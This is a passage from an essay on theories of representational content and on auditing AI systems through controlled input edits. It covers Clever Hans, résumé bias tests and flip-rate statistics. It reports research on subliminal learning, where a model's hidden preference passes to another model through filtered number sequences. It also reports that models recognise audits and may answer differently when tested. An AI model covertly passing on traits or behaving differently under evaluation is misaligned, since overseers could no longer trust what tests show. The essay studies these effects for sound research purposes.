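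Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation, because it is at least unclear what the child has learned. If an aeroplane would already have triggered the structure on the last day of the lessons, the lessons arguably produced something that responds to birds or aeroplanes. We can call the response to an aeroplane a mistake only if we already know that the lessons were about birds.

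### Whether training recruits indicators

Dretske also wanted content to help explain behaviour. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce herself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. You hear the pattern and believe that she has arrived. The same knocks frighten a fly, but any knocks of similar loudness would have. In Dretske's terms, the information that your friend has arrived causes your belief because the pattern carrying that information causes the belief. The information does not cause the fly's reaction. An observer could check this by changing the pattern but not the loudness.

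In later work, especially the book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske extended this idea to the history of a system. The two-metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes, so it would indicate the temperature even if nobody used it. An engineer connects it to the furnace because of what it indicates, and so gives it the function of indicating temperature. Dretske held that learning can make such connections without an engineer. If an internal state regularly accompanies food, and a movement made in that state brings a reward, the state may gain control over the movement. The state's physical properties explain how it triggers the movement now. What it indicated during learning explains why it came to control that movement and not another, so on this view the state's content explains behaviour.

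Training a neural network looks similar. For example, a tiny network might code each field on the clinic's form as +1 for yes and −1 for no, multiply each field by a weight, add the results, and refer the patient if the sum is positive. The smoker and postcode weights both start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them to predict who smokes, using logistic loss, the standard error measure for yes/no predictions. At the first step both weights grow, because both fields are correlated with smoking, but the postcode weight grows only 80% as much as the smoker weight. After that, the smoker weight keeps growing while the postcode weight settles at about 1.1.

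Training has given the postcode field an influence on the sum because the field correlates with smoking, which is close to what Dretske meant by recruitment. But the smoker weight is always larger than the postcode weight, so after the first step the network's decisions agree with Program A's on every form. Someone who saw only the decisions would have no sign that training had recruited the postcode field.

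The example also shows a tension in Dretske's view. By the strict definition, the postcode field carries information about where a patient lives but not about whether the patient smokes. Yet where patients live was useful in training only because it made smoking more likely. To say that training recruited the field as an indicator of smoking, we need a weaker notion of indication, under which a 90% correlation is enough.

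It is even harder to say what an internal state of a language model was recruited to indicate. Suppose a state becomes active when a text describes a smoker, and training increases its influence because it helps to predict words such as "cough". The state may have been recruited to indicate that someone smokes, or only that the text is about smoking. The two usually occur together in the training data, much as the magnetic field and the oxygen-free water do for the bacteria. Training therefore plausibly recruits indicators in Dretske's sense, but it may not determine what they indicate. To show that training recruited a particular state, we would need evidence of how that state gained its influence, which the finished model's answers do not provide.

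Dretske contrasted his view with accounts that let the output largely determine what a system believes. If instead the signal and its connections to the world fix the content, the receiver's response cannot change that content. The response can show that the receiver is sensitive to the signal, and carefully chosen inputs can show which of the signal's properties affect the response. By editing the clinic's forms, an observer can discover that Program B responds to the postcode field. But she has to investigate the patients to find out whether its referrals carry the information that a patient smokes.

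## Receiver-relative information: what a signal does for the system that gets it

On Dretske's view, a receiver's response to a signal cannot change the signal's content. On other accounts, the response helps determine that content. The British physicist Donald MacKay held that a message gets its meaning from its effect on what the receiver is ready to do. Someone who hears a forecast of rain may not move at all, but is now ready to take an umbrella when they leave. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson described information as "a difference which makes a difference". Both ideas imply that the same signal can inform two receivers differently, and that it carries no information for a receiver to whom it makes no difference.

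If a system's responses to a signal help determine the signal's content, an observer who records those responses seems better placed to identify the content than Dretske would allow. Whether her record is enough to identify it depends on what else helps determine it.

### The consumer of a signal

The philosopher Ruth Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, the system that responds to it. *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* summarises her account of signals between animals, in which a signal represents the conditions under which the consumer's response brings about the benefit it has the function of producing. This benefit must explain why selection kept the signalling system. The philosopher David Papineau applies the same idea to monkey calls in *Teleosemantics* (2016), where the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines when the call is true.

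"Function" has a historical meaning here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on this view, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led selection to preserve them. Hearts pump blood and make thumping sounds, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has that function. Similarly, a signal can be false because it keeps its function even when it fails to perform it. Some philosophers in this tradition also count learning as a kind of selection, in which case training a neural network could produce functions too.

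On Millikan's account, the magnetic organ in these bacteria represents oxygen-free water, because swimming where it pointed helped earlier bacteria only by taking them to such water. An experimenter who uses a magnet to point the organ elsewhere makes it misrepresent where that water is.

Philosophers usually test such accounts on the frog, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reprints a passage from a classic 1959 study of the frog's eye. Certain nerve fibres in the eye respond best when a dark object smaller than the fibre's field of view enters that field, stops, and then moves intermittently. They do not respond when only the background moves, and changes in lighting do not affect their response. The scientists were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

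The fibres would respond to a small dark pellet in the same way, and the frog would snap at it. The frog has made a mistake if the signal means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". On Millikan's account, the meaning depends on the systems that consume the signal, which here are the tongue and the stomach. Snapping at small dark things benefited earlier frogs when they were food, so the signal means something like "food here", even if most such things in a particular laboratory are pellets.

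As with the scanner that read coffee stains as ticks, a complete list of what triggers the frog's snapping would not show which snaps were mistakes. To identify the mistakes, an experimenter would also have to know what frogs gained from snapping.

Knowing the benefit doesn't fully settle what the signal means either. A snap feeds the frog only if the object is within reach and isn't poisonous, and only if no heron is waiting nearby. It seems wrong to say the signal means all of this, so the account needs a way to select one of the many conditions that must hold.

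The historical notion of function also implies something many people find hard to accept. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes a 1984 passage in which she imagines molecules accidentally forming your exact physical double. She concludes that the double would have no ideas, beliefs or hopes, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. Yet the double would presumably answer every question as you do. If Millikan is right, no behavioural test could distinguish a being with beliefs from one without them.

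Language models do not arise by accident, and a copy of a trained model presumably inherits the original's history, much as offspring inherit their parents'. But the case shows how much this account depends on history. Someone who sees only a system's answers can see what the consumer does but not why it came to do it.

### A game with a signal that is right 90% of the time

Simple models of communication can be used to calculate what the receiver contributes. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a signalling game between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The act and the state together determine what both players gain. Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally. Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so the players can be bacteria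 or computer programs.

In this example, Program B is the sender and a nurse is the receiver. Each patient is equally likely to smoke or not, and the program either refers the patient or does not. The nurse sees only this decision and then decides whether to book a lung test. Both gain one point when a smoker gets a test or a non-smoker gets none, and nothing otherwise. Program B's decision is right for 90% of patients.

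Skyrms defines the informational content of a signal in much the same way as Isaac, as a list of the changes it makes to the probabilities of the possible states. The entries for a referral are again about +0.85 for "smokes" and −2.32 for "does not smoke". They depend on the patients and on Program B, not on the nurse. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, point out that the informational content would be the same if the receiver responded to every signal with the worst possible act. If the nurse tested only the patients without a referral, she would be testing the wrong patients, but the two numbers would not change.

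A signal can also carry information about the receiver's acts. If the nurse always books a test after a referral and never otherwise, a referral raises the probability of a test from 50% to 100%, which gives an entry of +1. By this measure, the referral carries more information about what the nurse will do than about whether the patient smokes.

Skyrms also wanted to recover ordinary statements from these lists, and proposed that a signal states that one of the possibilities it has not ruled out is the case. The referral rules out neither possibility, so it would state nothing. Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that on this proposal no signal can be false. A signal can state that a patient smokes only if it never occurs when the patient does not smoke, but to state this falsely it would have to occur at least once in that case.

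Birch suggests that if a population of senders and receivers is close to a stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal, then a signal has the content it would carry in that arrangement. In the nearest such arrangement to the clinic's, a referral would presumably go to smokers and nobody else. The actual referral therefore means "smokes", and one referral in ten is false. Birch acknowledges that the nearest such arrangement is not always well defined.

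### Functional content

Shea and colleagues keep Skyrms's informational content in a slightly simplified form and add a second kind, which they call functional content. It depends on which states of the world help to keep the sender's and receiver's behaviour stable. A signal has functional content only if some process of selection has brought the system to an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Suppose that the clinic is in such an equilibrium because it keeps whatever arrangement works best, and that Program B has access to nothing better than the postcode. The calculation for a referral then has four steps:

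1. Find the baseline, which is what each side would gain if the receiver ignored the signals and always chose the single best act. If the nurse always booked a test, or never did, each side would gain half a point per patient on average.
2. Find what each side gains in each state when the receiver responds to the signal. After a referral the nurse books a test, so both sides gain 1 if the patient smokes and 0 if not.
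3. Keep only the states in which both sides do better than the baseline, and multiply the smaller of the two gains over the baseline by the probability of that state given the signal. Smoking gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and not smoking gets 0.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Smoking gets 1 and not smoking gets 0.

The functional content of a referral is therefore the unqualified "smokes", even though there is a 10% chance that a referred patient does not smoke. When Program B refers a non-smoker, its signal is false.

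If the clinic instead ran its service for everyone in the postcode area, both sides would gain a point when a resident got a test or a non-resident did not. A referral's functional content would then be "lives in the area", and no referral would be false, even though the record of forms, referrals and bookings would be the same.

One of the games that Shea and colleagues analyse makes the same point with fewer changes. The world has three equally likely states, but the sender has only two signals. Both players receive these payoffs:

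| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The players do best when the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and the other for state 3, and the receiver responds to the first with act 1 and to the second with act 3. Without signals, the receiver would always choose act 3 and gain 4 on average. The first signal also leads to a gain of 4 in state 2, so it improves on this baseline only in state 1. Its functional content is therefore "state 1", although the sender uses it just as often in state 2.

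If we raise the payoff for act 1 in state 2 from 4 to 5, the baseline is still 4, but the payoff in state 2 now exceeds it. The content becomes "state 1 or state 2", with weights of 75% and 25%. The change gives neither player a reason to behave differently, so an observer of their signals and acts could not detect that the content had changed. We might doubt that meaning should depend on such a small difference in payoff, and Shea and colleagues do not claim that their definition of functional content is final. But any account that ties content to benefit will have cases where the benefits differ without any difference in behaviour.

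Functional content also explains how a signal can be a lie. In another of their games, males signal their quality to females, and sending the signal for high quality lowers a low-quality male's payoff more than a high-quality male's. At equilibrium, all high-quality males send this signal, and enough low-quality males send it that half of these signals come from each kind. Females accept half of the males who send it. The signal rules out neither quality, so on Skyrms's proposal it has no content that could be false and cannot be a lie. Its functional content is "high quality", because only matings with high-quality males leave both sides better off than they would be without signals. The signal is therefore false when a low-quality male sends it, even though nothing in him has malfunctioned. This answers Birch's objection to accounts that treat all error as malfunction.

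The definition has difficulties when the two sides' interests diverge. Shea and colleagues describe a game in which the sender gains from a signal only in one state and the receiver only in another, so the signal's functional content differs between them. They also mention an equilibrium in which signalling leaves both players worse off than silence would. Under their definition, the signals then have no functional content.

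### Whether a monkey's call means "leopard" or "climb"

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other vervets that hear a call respond suitably, but they may have seen the predator themselves. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported an experiment that ruled this out by playing recorded calls from hidden loudspeakers when no predator was around. The monkeys tended to run into trees after a leopard call, look up after an eagle call and look down after a snake call.

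This is an input intervention. Only the call changed, so the differences in response show that vervets tell the call types apart and act on them. The experiment does not settle what a call stands for, because vervets would run into the trees whether they took the leopard call to mean that a leopard is near or as an instruction to climb.

Further experiments could rule out some simple instructions. If a monkey already high in a tree heard the call and stayed there, "climb" would be a poor translation. But "get to where a leopard cannot reach you" would fit, and so would "leopard". We can construct a matching instruction for every description of the danger. Millikan thinks the simplest signals describe and direct at the same time, which may be the most sensible answer for an animal that never needs to separate the two.

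The choice matters when a call seems mistaken. Birch notes that vervets occasionally give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. The call is then false if it is a report of a leopard, but it may be good advice if it is an instruction to climb. On the account of Shea and colleagues, the answer depends on how much the monkeys gain. They discuss an alarm call that mostly protects monkeys from snakes but also gives some protection from wild dogs, and conclude that its functional content would then involve both. Similarly, if climbing helps against cheetahs, the leopard call means something closer to "leopard or cheetah", and the monkey that saw the cheetah made no mistake. A biologist could investigate this by comparing how many vervets survive when they climb and when they do not, which would measure benefits as well as responses.

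Some biologists reject talk of information in animal signals altogether. Birch cites Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan, who criticise even the modest claim that calls carry information in Shannon's sense. They argue that calls influence listeners more directly. A loud, abrupt sound, for example, startles a listener and captures its attention whether or not the sound stands for anything, and the caller may benefit. Defenders of the informational view reply that listeners respond to calls because calls give them information about their surroundings.

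The playback results are compatible with both positions, since both predict that a call will change what listeners do. They count against a crude version of the influence view, in which alarm calls merely frighten listeners. All three calls signal danger, but the monkeys run in response to one and look up or down in response to the others. In a more careful version, each sound would trigger its own learned or inherited response without the monkey representing any predator.

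The signalling games suggest that selection would normally weaken a response to a signal if the response harmed receivers on average. In the game about male quality, females keep accepting some males because the signal comes from a high-quality male often enough. A signal that carries no useful information can probably keep influencing receivers only if it exploits a response they need for something else. This supports the informational view for signals with a long history of shared benefit, but not for signals without one.

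### Information that a receiver can use

A receiver may also fail to benefit from a signal because it cannot decode it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's sense, these messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them, but they are close to useless to anyone without that power.

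To measure this difference, Xu and colleagues specify a set V of prediction rules that the receiver can apply. Let H_V(Y) be the average surprise, in bits, that remains about Y when the receiver uses the best rule in V and has no signal, and let H_V(Y|X) be the same quantity when it also has the signal X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the measure as an observer-relative generalisation of Shannon information.

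Take the clinic where the two fields are independent, each is yes for half the patients, and a patient needs a referral when exactly one field is yes. Suppose a receiver can only multiply each field by a weight, add the results and turn the sum into a probability. No choice of weights gives it any advantage over guessing, so the form carries 0 usable bits for this receiver about who needs a referral. A receiver that can look up all four combinations gets 1 bit from the same form.

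If another component first works out whether the two fields differ and passes on the answer, the simple receiver also gets 1 bit. This processing creates usable information, whereas by the data-processing inequality, processing can only preserve or reduce Shannon information. Unlike mutual information, usable information is also asymmetric. Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, so a receiver may learn a lot about an encrypted message from the original but almost nothing about the original from the encrypted version.

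Usable information helps with language models because it gives a feature of a prompt a high score only if the receiver can extract it, whereas mutual information gives every feature the maximum score. We still have to choose the receiver, and the relevant one is the rest of the network. A researcher's decoder may extract features that the network cannot, or miss features that the network can extract.

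Behaviour can show that a system is able to use the information in a signal, but not that it is unable to. If a system answers questions about an encrypted text correctly and consistently, and could not have got the answers elsewhere, it must have been able to decode the text. A system that answers badly may lack the ability or may not be using it.

Usable information does not explain error, however. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a version of the measure for individual cases, which is negative when the receiver would have predicted better by ignoring the signal. For a receiver who uses Program B's referrals to predict smoking as well as possible, this score is +0.85 for a referred smoker and −2.32 for a referred non-smoker, the same numbers as before. The negative score shows that the referral misled someone trying to predict smoking. If she had been trying to predict where patients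 live, the same referral would have scored positive. Xu and colleagues specify what the receiver is trying to predict before they measure anything, but for an opaque system, what it is trying to predict is what we want to find out.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

In experiments on subliminal learning, the effect of a signal depends on the receiver. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the phenomenon in 2025 and published a version in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it write data unrelated to animals, including sequences of numbers. After filtering out any recognisable trace of the preference, they trained a second model, the student, on this data. The student came to prefer the same animal.

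Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started training from different random weights, and offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher and the student begin as copies of one base model, and a small change to the teacher's weights produces its preference. Under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data moves the student's weights in a direction that agrees with that change. The argument does not apply if the student starts from different weights.

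Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student need to share. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small language models whose versions differ in known ways. Each teacher learned to favour an animal and then wrote number sequences, which the researchers filtered and used to train students. Control students trained on numbers from a base model without the preference. The researchers then measured the probability each student gave to the animal's name when asked about preferences. The table gives the share of runs in which a student's probability exceeded every control's, and the median gain in those runs.

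| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |

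Transfer therefore does not require a shared base model, though sharing one makes a large difference. Even in the Pythia runs where both properties differed, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would rarely produce more than about 590. The typical gain was small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained so long that its general command of language had begun to decline. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between models than within one.

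The advantage of sharing the teacher's base model seems to depend on the training method. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. However, those probabilities can include the probabilities of animal names, even when no animal appears in the text.

The researchers also investigated which feature of the numbers transmits the preference. They recorded how often the biased teacher began a sequence with each number, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across a teacher's answers removed most of the effect in a larger model, GPT-4.1 nano. So the frequencies may transmit the preference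 in some models, and the order of the numbers may do so in others.

The effect also depends on how far each model has got in its training. Teachers made from an early version of a Pythia model wrote numbers that affected later versions more than that early version. Tang and colleagues conclude that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately, and that weak transfer to one student does not rule out strong transfer to another. Someone who tested a set of number sequences on a single student and saw no effect therefore could not conclude that the sequences were harmless to other students.

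These results fit Bateson's description of information, since the same numbers make a large difference to one model and almost none to another. It is much less clear that the numbers mean anything to the student. They change its weights during training, but a student that doesn't develop a preference for owls hasn't misread them in any sense. No selection process kept the numbers in use because of this effect, so they have no functional content about owls on the account of Shea and colleagues. Subliminal learning is closer to Rendall, Owren and Ryan's claim that animal calls influence receivers without informing them.

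### Counting the information that a system needs

If benefit separates influence from meaning, we need a way to measure benefit that does not depend on a long evolutionary history. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose counting only the information that a system needs to keep existing. They object that evolutionary accounts such as Millikan's do not clearly apply to synthetic organisms or non-living systems, and they want a measure that depends on how a system works now, whatever its origin.

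Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure compares what happens to a system with what would have happened if its states had not been correlated with its environment. They first define viability, the degree to which the system still exists at a later time. They suggest measuring it as the negative entropy of the system's possible states, because a living thing stays within a narrower range of states than its remains do. They then scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and calculate how much viability falls.

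Their examples are a rock, a hurricane and a bird that hides food. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to turn to dust within a year, so the information they carry about their fields has almost no value for them. A hurricane would be about as likely to survive the next hour if we moved it to any other stretch of warm sea with cool air above it. But if we move birds to random forests after they have hidden their food for the winter, they cannot find it, and more of them die.

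Only some correlations matter, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the scrambling that removes the most information without reducing viability. The remaining bits are the meaningful ones. Suppose that a bird's memory carries 2 bits about which of four trees holds its food and 1 bit about whether the sky was cloudy when it hid the food. Scrambling either of the bits about the trees affects the bird's survival, but scrambling the bit about the sky does not. So 2 of the bird's 3 bits of information about its environment are meaningful. The content of a particular memory is the probability distribution over the trees that remains after the irrelevant correlation with the sky is removed.

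The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if it could not sense the food. The nurse who responds to each referral with the wrong act is a similar case. In both cases the signal carries plenty of information and affects behaviour, but the receiver would be better off without it.

An experimenter can study this kind of information without examining the bird's brain or knowing how its ancestors lived, by moving birds between forests and counting the survivors. But her evidence includes more than the birds' responses, because a record of where each bird searched would not show that birds starved when they searched in the wrong places.

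### What an AI system stands to lose

It is hard to say what would count as viability for an AI system. If we apply the definition literally, the file that holds a language model's weights resembles the rock, because it stays the same whether the model's answers are right or wrong, unless somebody deletes it. Scrambling the forms that reach Program A would do nothing to the program within the hour. Within a year, the clinic might notice that the referrals no longer suited the patients and replace the program, so over that period the forms would have some value for its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the researcher choose the timescale, and here that choice determines whether the information is meaningful.

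Success at a task is a more natural measure. We could scramble a feature of the input and count how many more mistakes the system makes. This is useful if we want to know whether the clinic's program does the clinic's job. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that when someone outside the system sets the goal, the resulting information has meaning for that person and not for the system. Their objection matters if we claim that the system interprets its input, but less so if we only want to know which information the task requires.

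Training might supply a goal that belongs more closely to the system. Gradient descent preserves and strengthens whatever reduces a model's errors, so we could treat the reduction in error as the benefit and the rest of the network as the consumer. This fits Millikan's account fairly well if learning counts as selection. But, as with Dretske's recruited indicators, the benefit may not determine a single content. If developers train a model to give answers that human raters approve, a state that helps it advise smokers may represent either that the patient smokes or that the rater believes this, and the two differ only when the rater is wrong.

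An AI agent that had to earn the money for its own computing time would be closer to the bird. If it misread its customers' requests, it would eventually stop running, and we could find out which information it needed by scrambling those requests. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow that robots and other non-living systems could in principle maintain themselves in this way. Most systems that people now assess depend on their owners to keep them running.

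On all these proposals about benefit, a signal's content depends partly on what the receiver does with it, so evidence about behaviour is necessary. That evidence is incomplete, however, because the same responses can succeed under one standard and fail under another. An observer could record Program B's decision on every possible form and everything the nurse did afterwards. The observer would still need to find out which decisions the clinic counted as mistakes to tell whether a referral means "smokes" or "lives in the area".

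## What controlled changes to the input can show

An observer can find out which field a program acts on without knowing what the clinic counts as a mistake. She needs only the program and some blank forms. She can test whether a field affects the decision as scientists test for other causes, by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. This is an input intervention, like playing recorded alarm calls to the vervets, and the argument from it has two premises:

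1. The observer changed feature F and nothing else that could affect the output.
2. The output changed by more than chance would explain.

If both are true, the system acted on F and so must have registered it. No other argument from behaviour alone supports such firm conclusions about what happened inside the system.

Suppose the observer submits a form with yes in both fields, then submits it again with the smoker field changed to no. Program A refers the patient the first time but not the second. Program B refers the patient both times. Two forms have done what took about 22 ordinary patients when she could only watch. (No edit separates Programs B and C, which decide alike on every form.)

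### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans appeared to add, read and tell the date. He tapped his hoof to answer questions from his owner, Mr von Osten, and from strangers when von Osten was away. Thousands of spectators, including trick trainers, watched for months without finding a signal. That September a group of thirteen men, among them a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for deliberate tricks and found none.

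*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that explained the horse's success. Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did, so that the horse's tiredness or mood could not account for the difference in results. In the addition test, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum. Pfungst later fitted the horse with large blinders that could hide the questioner.

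| Task | What varied | Correct answers with it | Correct answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | The questioner knew the number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | The questioner knew the sum | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |
| Tapping a requested number | Hans could see the questioner | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

Hans therefore depended on something he saw the questioner do. Pfungst found out what it was by watching von Osten, not from the test with blinders. Von Osten bent forward very slightly after asking a question, and his head jerked up, just visibly, when Hans had tapped the right number of times. Other successful questioners did the same without knowing it.

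Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. Lowering his head made Hans start tapping in 29 of 30 tests, even without a question. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times. These tests established which cue Hans used without anyone examining his brain. But the experiments could confirm the cue only after somebody had thought of it, and Stumpf doubted that the investigation would have got beyond "visual stimuli in general" without Pfungst.

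An earlier version of the blinder test shows how the first premise can fail. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. He answered 72% of those correctly. Across those 39 tests and the 25 in which he certainly could not see the questioner, he was right about half the time. Several people concluded that he could answer without seeing anyone, because they thought the blinders had removed a feature that was still present.

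### Edited résumés

Researchers now use the same design on language models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of real résumés that differed only in names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. The names suggested the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (man or woman). Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over the four.

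With a simple prompt, four models whose weights are public invited Black and White candidates to interview at rates less than 2 percentage points apart. Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and the culture description from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote a short justification first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

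Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was the cause, but deleting it made little difference. The results are good evidence that these models, all from 2024 and 2025, acted on the names or pronouns in the longer prompts, but we cannot tell from them why the company details mattered.

### Whether only one feature changed

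Researchers can vary a candidate's race only indirectly, by changing a name that may also suggest an age, a social class or a country of birth. With only one name per group, they cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of that name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, therefore used two names for each group, although more would be better.

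In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the candidates' names and added a line saying which college's alumni network each candidate belonged to. Models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The two pairs of colleges are in the same two cities and have broadly similar standing, but Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige, region and academic focus as well as race. Their best evidence that race was responsible came from altering the models' internal states rather than from further changes to the input.

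*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) uses 14.8 million prompts to compare four ways of indicating who a user is: a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit label. In Young and Matthews's summary, different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, so the apparent bias varied in size and direction. We should expect this if each cue also carries other information. Rewriting a prompt in another dialect, for instance, changes most of its wording.

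Some researchers use language models to make and check the edits. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes two versions of each input and another discards features whose edits change more than they should. Some of the remaining edits still differ in what they change. To vary gender, the system might swap pronouns, write "male Director", or turn "Neil" into "Neila". The last edit also replaces a common name with a rare one. Where the researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4 preferred female candidates, the preference ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the edit.

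*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a further precaution for software that matches patients to clinical trials. Neither the model that edits a patient's chart nor the model that checks the edit sees the software's original decision, so neither can tailor the edit to reverse it.

Adding a phrase can be a less controlled change than replacing one. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a section headed "Additional Patient Context" to each case it edits. If the model then changes its urgency rating, it may have responded to the phrase in that section or to the addition of any section. Comparing two versions that both have the section, one with a neutral phrase, would separate these explanations.

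The order of the inputs can also affect the results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about applicants who differed only in name. When the models ranked applicants side by side, they favoured whoever was listed first, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the experiment. A researcher who always listed the same group first would have mistaken it for a preference for that group. A system with a memory may also respond differently to the second version of an input because it has already seen the first, so it is safer to give each version to a fresh copy of the system.

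### Whether the edited input is too strange

An edit that changes only one feature can still produce an input that the system would hardly ever receive. Arcuschin and colleagues mention a loan application from a "Miguel Garcia" with a Hindu affiliation. In a longer clinic record, changing the smoker field to "no" might leave in place a doctor's note that the patient smokes twenty cigarettes a day. The system's response to such a record may depend mostly on how it handles contradictions.

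The argument still holds for the edited input, because if the output changed, the system acted on the feature there. But it becomes doubtful whether the system does the same with ordinary inputs, which is usually what people care about. The observer could edit the doctor's note to match, but then she has changed two features. Often she has to choose between changing only one feature and keeping the record realistic.

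The models may also respond differently because the input looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran report that models nearly always identified undisguised audits, and that the models treated two otherwise identical applicants as tied whether they differed in race or in a hobby. Such a tie is weak evidence of how the same model would treat real applications, since no two are identical.

### Separating an effect from chance

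A language model's output is usually partly random, so its answer may change even when the prompt does not. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu and M. (2026) ran sixteen invented medical cases through a clinical AI system ten times each. The system's recommended action differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The figure was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs. An observer who edited one case once and saw a different answer could easily mistake this instability for an effect of the edit.

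Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the feature does. Suppose that a model refers a patient with probability p if the form says "smoker" and q if it says "non-smoker". Two runs on the same form disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Call the average of these the floor. Then two runs on different forms disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = floor + (p − q)²

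The flip rate exceeds the floor by only the square of the effect, so a sizeable effect may barely raise it. If the model refers 55% of smokers and 45% of otherwise identical non-smokers, the floor is 49.5% and the flip rate is 50.5%. As Bellibatlu and M. point out, a flip rate close to the floor is therefore no evidence that a system ignores the feature.

It helps to count the two directions separately. In 400 pairs, this model would refer only the smoker about 121 times and only the non-smoker about 81 times. If the feature had no effect, an imbalance this large would occur about once in 200 experiments. Karvonen and Marks, and Arcuschin and colleagues, both use McNemar's test, which makes this kind of comparison.

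However, counting directions can miss a field that affects every decision. Suppose that, in the clinic where the fields are independent, a program refers a patient when exactly one field is yes. Changing the smoker field from no to yes produces a referral for half the patients and cancels one for the other half, so the two counts are equal. The flip rate does show that the field matters, since it is 100% and the floor is zero. An observer who does not know what kind of program she has should check both the flip rate and the direction counts.

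Some researchers remove the randomness by making the model choose its most probable word every time, as in the triage experiment. They still need controls, because if two answers are almost equally probable, even an extra comma might change which one the model gives. The observer should therefore compare her edit with edits that ought not to matter. She should also allow for the number of features she tests. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their second experiment, and the usual 5% threshold would produce about 69 false alarms even if no model treated any patient differently.

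### Why finding no effect proves less

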